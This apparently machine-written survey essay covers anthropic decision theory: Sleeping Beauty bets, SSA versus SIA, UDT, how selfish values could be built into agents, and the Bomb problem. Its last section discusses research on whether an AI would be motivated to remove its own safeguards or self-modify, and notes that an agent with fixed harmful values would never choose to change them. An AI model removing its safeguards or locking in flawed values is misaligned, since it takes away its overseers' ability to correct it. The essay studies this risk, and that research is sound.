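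In Armstrong's view, learning her room changes what she wants as well as what she knows, because she stops caring about the person in Room 2. A trader could exploit this. Before she knew her room, he could sell her the ticket for 65 cents, agreeing to cancel the sale if she was in Room 2. If she then learned she was in Room 1, he could buy it back for 55 cents. She would lose ten cents in Room 1 and gain nothing in Room 2. Armstrong accepted that she must either stick to her earlier commitment or risk such losses.

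Dai's next example involved no copies. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. To a person who hears "heads", a ticket that pays $1 on heads seems to be worth up to 99 cents. But Dai argued that under Armstrong's rule, a selfish person should average over everyone who might be her, meaning everyone who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, these people gain 1 − x on average in the heads world, and the one such person loses x in the tails world, so she should pay at most 50 cents. An agent following this rule would change its odds only when evidence completely ruled out a possible world, so it would never change them in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens somewhere.

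Armstrong replied that the average should cover all 100 people. If everyone who hears "heads" buys, 99 people gain 1 − x in the heads world and one loses x in the tails world, so the most they should pay is 99 cents. Dai pointed out that Armstrong had averaged more narrowly for the Beauty in Room 1. Armstrong then suggested that a narrow average must account for how much more likely a person is to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads.

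This gives 99 cents again, and the same correction restores the price of ⅔ in Room 1. However, it uses the probability that Beauty is in Room 1 if the coin landed tails, which is the kind of probability Armstrong wanted to avoid. Dai thought UDASSA, his earlier theory of weighted observers, was a better place to look for an account of selfish preferences, though he still didn't know how to handle copying or death.

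By 2017 Armstrong had split selfishness in two. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A "physically" selfish Beauty doesn't care what happens if only Snow White exists. A "psychologically" selfish one cares about whoever exists after heads, since that person has the same mind. For the original tails ticket, their calculations are:

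Physical: ¼·(−x) + ¼·0 + ½·(1−x) = ½ − ¾x

Psychological: ¼·(−x) + ¼·(−x) + ½·(1−x) = ½ − x

The first pays up to ⅔ and the second up to ½. Armstrong concluded that selfishness "is not a stable concept". We therefore can't use the bets to work out what a selfish person should do until we know what counts as herself.

### Do these probabilities depend on values?

Cousin_it complained that UDT, which Dai had devised to understand anthropic reasoning, mostly hid the problem, and argued that someone who went through many copyings and remembered them all would see some results more often than others, so there ought to be a fact about what to expect. Dai replied with a case where a person is copied twice each round, everyone bets on whether they are the original, and only the original survives to the next round. The survivor remembers always having been the original, yet twice as many people win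 by betting on "copy". Cousin_it thought that killing observers to change the frequencies was cheating.

In *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018), cousin_it proposed a way for UDT to find an answer. In each round of a game, an event with odds of 1 to N turns you into N² copies. Otherwise you remain one person. You choose between a dollar for each copy if the event happens and a dollar if it doesn't. With N = 10, the event is a tenth as likely as not under SSA. SIA multiplies its odds by the 100 copies, so it is ten times as likely as not. Everyone keeps their memories and plays again.

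Suppose a UDT agent values each future copy by the average of the weights that SSA and SIA would give it. A player who remembers being copied in five rounds and not copied in three will bet on being copied again, because her choices mostly affect descendants who have a high weight under SIA and a low one under SSA. With N = 10, her record favours SIA by 100 to 1. She acts as though she had discovered that SIA is true, and players with the opposite record act as though they had discovered that SSA is true.

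Commenters were unsure how much this shows. One pointed out that suitable weights for the copies could make an agent appear to learn in almost any way, including ways that break the rules of probability. The agent can also "learn" only a rule that already has some weight in its values, so the result does not explain where the weights come from.

Others hold that probabilities have a basis independent of decisions. Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, calls the betting arguments a red herring, because decision theory relies on probability theory and not the reverse. Building on work by the statistician Radford Neal, Van Horn treats everything Beauty experiences on waking as evidence, even a fly on the wall. If the coin lands tails, she wakes twice, so that exact experience has two chances to occur. If q is the probability that Tuesday repeats Monday's experience exactly, her confidence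 in heads should be 1/(3 − q). This is ½ if the two days' experiences are certain to be identical and ⅓ if they are certain to differ.

The formula gives a definite answer without reference to values, but the answer can depend on trivial details. If Beauty is a computer program that receives only random bits, her confidence in heads is 0.5 when she wakes, 0.4 after one bit and about 0.36 after two, even though the bits are unrelated to the coin.

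DiGiovanni (2024), in *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT*, argues more directly that beliefs should not depend on values. The essay defends people who combine SIA, or a broad form of SSA, with evidential decision theory (EDT). Critics object that such people accept bets that are certain to lose. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of ⅔, and EDT counts the winnings twice because she would accept on both days:

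⅓·(−19) + ⅔·(2·6) ≈ $1.67

She therefore takes every bet and loses $2 overall, however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she wins $17 and loses $19, and if it lands tails, she loses $14 and wins $12.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bets. If she can't, she has to choose by what she believes when she wakes, and she no longer has the Sunday point of view. The loss also depends on her following EDT and caring about her winnings on the other day. Giving up SIA to avoid the loss would mean adjusting her beliefs about a coin to suit her decision theory and how altruistic she is, and DiGiovanni can think of no other subject where that would make sense.

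Refusing to update can also lose money in expectation. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, God tosses a coin and gives red jackets to one of ten people on heads and to all ten on tails. Everyone in red can take a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person who gets a jacket and does not update expects to gain ½·6 − ½·1 = $2.50 by accepting. But before the jackets were handed out, that person's expected gain from planning to accept if given one was ½·(1/10)·6 − ½·1 = −$0.20.

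These replies persuade only those who think an agent need not act as it would have chosen to from an earlier point of view. Someone who would pay in the counterfactual mugging thinks it should, and will still count Beauty's certain loss as a mistake.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai himself was unsure where such preferences would come from, since ordinary life gives people little reason to form a view on whether to add or average over their own copies. Kosoy replied that her own theory gives definite answers in these cases, but she called its behaviour "quite bizarre". One way to accept it would be to hold that only the best-off of several copies matters. She thought anthropic reasoning might become a matter of preference again if she relaxed the principle behind this behaviour.

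## Selfish values in humans and artificial agents

Armstrong could not say what a selfish Beauty should pay for a ticket until he had decided who counted as herself. Ordinary people rarely have this problem. They favour themselves over strangers from early childhood, although no one is born with a description of themselves in their brain. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asked how this is possible.

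Genes cannot supply the description, because identical twins are born with almost the same genes, yet each grows up favouring a different person. Dai's readers suggested other sources. One pointed out that we feel only our own pleasures and pains. Another thought that infants first form the idea of a person, then learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, because they share other people's feelings only in part. Dai assumed that evolution had made people selfish. He wanted to know what decision procedure it had given them, or how one would program selfishness, and what this implies about the values people should have.

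### Three designs for a selfish agent

One option is to score only the agent's own perceptions, as AIXI does. AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that considers every program that could be producing its perceptions. Shorter programs get more weight, as in UDASSA, and AIXI drops any program that conflicts with what it has perceived. A reward signal is among the perceptions, and AIXI picks the action a with the highest score:

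score(a) = Σ 2^(−length of q) · (total future reward if q is running and AIXI does a)

Here q ranges over the programs that remain. The agent needs no description of itself, because nobody else's reward ever reaches it.

Such an agent refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. One commenter showed this with a toy version of AIXI that considers only two programs, one for each result of Omega's coin. Perceiving tails rules out the heads program, so the toy version refuses, like any other agent that updates. The full AIXI is harder to analyse because it works with streams of perceptions rather than worlds. It is unclear how to explain Omega's offer to it, and some of the programs that fit a tails result might reward payment. AIXI also cannot locate itself in any world it considers, because those worlds are all computable and AIXI is not.

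A designer could instead write a description of the agent into a fixed utility function over world histories. A robot might value the welfare of "the robot with serial number 4417" in every world where that robot exists. This selfish robot would pay Omega if it used UDT, because the $10,000 would also go to robot 4417. Its utility function never changes, so its later choices follow its earlier plans. Human babies, unlike robots built in a factory, have no such description installed in them.

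Dai's remaining design needs no description because its utility function narrows as the agent learns. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If it wakes behind a blue door, it stops caring about people behind doors of other colours. After enough observations it cares only about itself. Like the toy AIXI, this agent refuses to pay Omega. The toy AIXI refuses because it has removed the heads world from its beliefs. This agent may still give the heads world a weight of ½, but it no longer cares what the person there receives, because that person saw heads.

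Neither is reflectively consistent, because before the toss each would agree to be rewritten so that it would pay. Dai thought it plausible that humans work in one of these two ways, or once did and have since turned themselves into agents with a fixed description.

### Copying a selfish person

One reader thought that the mugging had no right answer, and asked whether it was the only objection to an agent that scores its own perceptions. Dai gave another. Someone is about to copy you, and one of the two resulting people will then have a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for themselves and 2 units for the other. If you are equally likely to become either of them, the two policies compare as follows:

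EU(always give) = ½·0 + ½·2 = 1

EU(always take) = ½·1 + ½·0 = ½

Before you are copied, you prefer that the copy who gets the choice gives. But if that copy is selfish, it will take, because taking gets it 1 unit and giving gets it nothing. You would therefore give up as much as half a unit in advance to become a person whose copies give.

Some readers refused to pay Omega because the $10,000 was already out of reach. That reply does not work here, because both copies exist and the 2 units are available. But the argument needs a probability of becoming the copy with the choice, the kind of probability Dai had questioned in the vaccine game. If that probability is p, giving is worth 2(1 − p) and taking is worth p, so giving is better only when p is below ⅔. A person sure of becoming the chooser would have no reason to change.

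### Whether "me" needs a description

Vladimir Nesov replied to Dai that selfishness needs only a pointer to oneself. A computer can store a number that gives the position of some data on its disk. The same number would refer to different data on another computer, but it still works if the original computer is moved to another room. Similarly, a brain could hold the goal "look after the person whose brain this is" without containing any facts about that person. Nesov thought an instinctive sense of oneself was enough to identify that person, and that the agent could fill in the details later from memory and from accounts of its own behaviour.

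This largely solves the puzzle about birth but leaves the conflict between copies unresolved. Copying a brain duplicates the pointer, and each duplicate points to the brain that holds it, so the copy with the choice still takes the 1 unit for itself. You could instead follow the pointer once, before the copying, and from then on value whoever fits the description you found. Both copies fit it equally well, so the one with the choice gives up 1 unit to give the other 2. But this would make you an agent with a fixed description. Nesov's pointer explains how a human could make that change but doesn't settle whether a human should.

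Another reader suggested treating selfishness as a goal that the agent only partly knows, just as an AI system might be unsure what its makers want. Such an agent would not freeze its present values, because they would only be its best estimate, and it would learn more from each observation about whom it was meant to favour. The reader concluded that this amounts to a fixed utility function. The suggestion also assumes that there is a fact to discover about who the favoured person is. It is hard to see what that fact could be before the copying, since both copies have the same past.

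### Freeze, rewind or keep

Dai thought that an AI built to narrow its values would freeze them instead, because it judges any change by its present values. Suppose it cares about everyone who shares its observations so far, and expects someone to copy it and offer the choice above. Both copies will share those observations, so giving is worth 2 by its present values and taking is worth 1. If its values narrow again when one copy learns that it has the choice, that copy will take. Freezing its values prevents this and gains 1 unit. The AI also wouldn't go back to wider values, because it would then give up its own welfare for strangers, which is a loss by its present values.

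According to Dai, humans instead judge themselves by something mysterious called "normativity" or "philosophy", which can condemn the values they already have. A person might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values, and try to undo the changes. If they return to the values they had before their first observation, they care about everyone and are no longer selfish. Or they might keep their present way of deciding even though it fails its own test, perhaps because they value not having an alien one. Dai did not know which of the three to recommend.

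Rewinding removes selfishness only because Dai's narrowing agent began by caring about everyone, which he assumed in order to have a concrete example. If human values were selfish from the start, rewinding them would not remove the selfishness.

One reader wondered whether human values are really selfish. People might instead have an unexamined false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. The reader compared such people to a machine that makes paperclips only because it cannot stop assuming that this produces the most staples. If so, giving up selfishness would correct a mistake about the world without sacrificing any value. The reader doubted that brain science alone could settle this, because deciding what counts as someone's "true values" already involves moral judgement.

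### The Bomb problem

A case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* shows what freezing changes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, recommends taking Left. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each option will lead to, you should take the better one, which is Right.

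Dai replied that the case is ambiguous because it does not specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it took Left. A bomb in the real box then means that the predictor made its rare mistake, and UDT also recommends Right.

If the simulation did see a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone with indexical values takes Right, because the simulation will end whatever it chooses, while a real person who takes Left will burn. UDT scores whole histories instead. If burning to death is as bad as losing B dollars, a policy of taking Left costs 10^(−24)·B on average, because the bomb is there only if the predictor makes a mistake. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is therefore better unless B is above 10^26, and UDT cannot count only the harm to "me".

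A commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to choosing Left before opening their eyes, and would choose Right only if they had missed the chance to commit. Dai agreed that such a person would want to commit. But he thought someone who hadn't done so could still say that Right was rational given their values, and he did not know how to answer them without showing that indexical values are wrong.

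The commenter then suggested that this person could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who saw it without having made a commitment. With their values frozen at that point, they would still take Right, whereas someone who froze their values before looking would take Left.

Dai accepted this, but pointed out that the person would no longer be selfish in the ordinary way. If someone copied them the next day, they would have to divide their concern between the copies by a rule fixed in advance. UDT allows unequal shares, but it does not allow each copy to start favouring itself. Dai thought people might want to consider such a change for a long time before making it, and that they probably could not make it binding without future technology.

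### Must a later self follow an earlier plan?

Vanessa Kosoy thinks a rational agent would settle the conflict. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she argued that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to is irrational. She compared this failure to hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences between two rewards reverse as the rewards come closer.

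For example, suppose someone values a reward of V dollars in t days at V/(1 + t). They prefer $10 today to $15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5 to them. But they prefer $15 in 31 days, which they value at 0.47, to $10 in 30 days, which they value at 0.32. When the thirtieth day arrives, they will want to take the $10 instead of waiting as planned. Kosoy accepts that real people may have both kinds of conflict, but she expects rational agents to resolve them by internal negotiation and become fully coherent.

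The case for a bargain is weaker between copies than between one person's selves on different days. Someone who faces the same temptation every week can gain from a bargain with their later selves, since each self benefits when the others keep to it. The copy in Dai's example chooses once and gets nothing from the other copy in return, so any agreement has to come before the copying, and something has to enforce it afterwards. Dai, who had not studied the mathematics of Kosoy's theory, still regarded most of his own problems as wide open. In his experience, new difficulties usually appear when an approach seems close to solving a philosophical problem.

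DiGiovanni, who defends updating on one's own situation, denies that there is anything to resolve. Dai raised a puzzle about this view in March 2024. Agents that expect their later selves to act against their present preferences have a reason to stop updating and to give up indexical values. Their successors will inherit the change, so over time agents that no longer update will make almost all decisions. Dai found it odd that almost no one would be updating if updating is correct.

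DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them. Someone who isn't bound this way is in a different position, so it is not surprising that a different choice is best for them.

Dai then imagined a person who resolves to stop updating once they have solved the relevant philosophical problems, and to use the prior they hold today. When that time comes, they might think that at fifteen they would have made the same resolution, with the prior they held then, if they had known about the idea. They could regard the missing resolution as a historical accident and act as if they had made it. The same reasoning could take them back to even earlier priors, so a resolution to stop updating could lead them to undo updates they had already made.

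DiGiovanni did not see updating as a mistake to correct. It might look like a mistake to a hypothetical predecessor who had to choose a plan before knowing who they would be, but DiGiovanni is not in that position. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have the power to set their values permanently.

Dai did not claim to have settled the dispute. He thought the right prior would be obvious if people ran a decision theory with a definite algorithm, but that they are guided by ideas instead, and he did not know what philosophers would eventually recommend. He said he was in "essentially the same epistemic position" as in 2011.

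### Selfishness and updatelessness in AI systems

Dai has been more definite about AI. He wrote in 2011 that building selfish AIs would probably be a bad idea, and in the discussion of Bomb he didn't think it made sense to give an AI values that refer to itself. That UDT can't represent such values is therefore a problem when people apply it to themselves, but not a reason to avoid using it in AIs.

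By 2024 he had a different objection to building UDT into AIs. He still thought it better than any other specific decision theory he knew, but no longer fully endorsed it. If he ever followed something like UDT, it would be because he had come to think it right. An AI with UDT built in would keep using it until it decided to stop. If UDT is reflectively consistent, which is what makes it attractive, the AI would never decide to stop, even if the theory contained an error.

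In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved some results about when an agent has no incentive to change how it makes decisions. They want to know whether an AI system would be motivated to remove its own safeguards. Their main assumption is that only outward behaviour matters, so two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same behaviour once all self-modifications have taken effect. An environment that rewarded robots simply for rewriting their own code would break this assumption.

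An agent using UDT1.1, which chooses a complete policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, by doing directly what the modified agent would have done. The two policies therefore have equal expected utility.

Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already planned every response does not need to trust its later self. So they also study Dai's original version, UDT1.0, which chooses one response at a time. They prove a similar result for an agent that knows the rule it will use later but not which actions the rule will select. The proof allows each self-modification to change only one response, and assumes that the agent's separate choices do not work against each other. The agent must also be able to estimate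 how good its best later action will be as accurately as if it knew which action that was.

The proofs use a fixed utility function, so they do not apply to an agent whose values narrow as it learns. They also hold whether or not the utility function is a good one. An agent with harmful values would therefore have just as little reason to change them, which supports Dai's worry about building in a theory that people do not fully understand.

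The prior may also be poor. An agent with limited computing power starts with nearly arbitrary beliefs about the logical consequences of what it knows, and under UDT it would follow the plans that look best given those beliefs. Demski and colleagues think it should act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage. They illustrate this with a mugging in which you first see some practice tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

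If Omega bases its payment on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. So how far back an agent should go in choosing a prior depends on which of its possible situations the predictor considers. Demski and colleagues have not yet found conditions that would make an agent with limited computing power reason this way.
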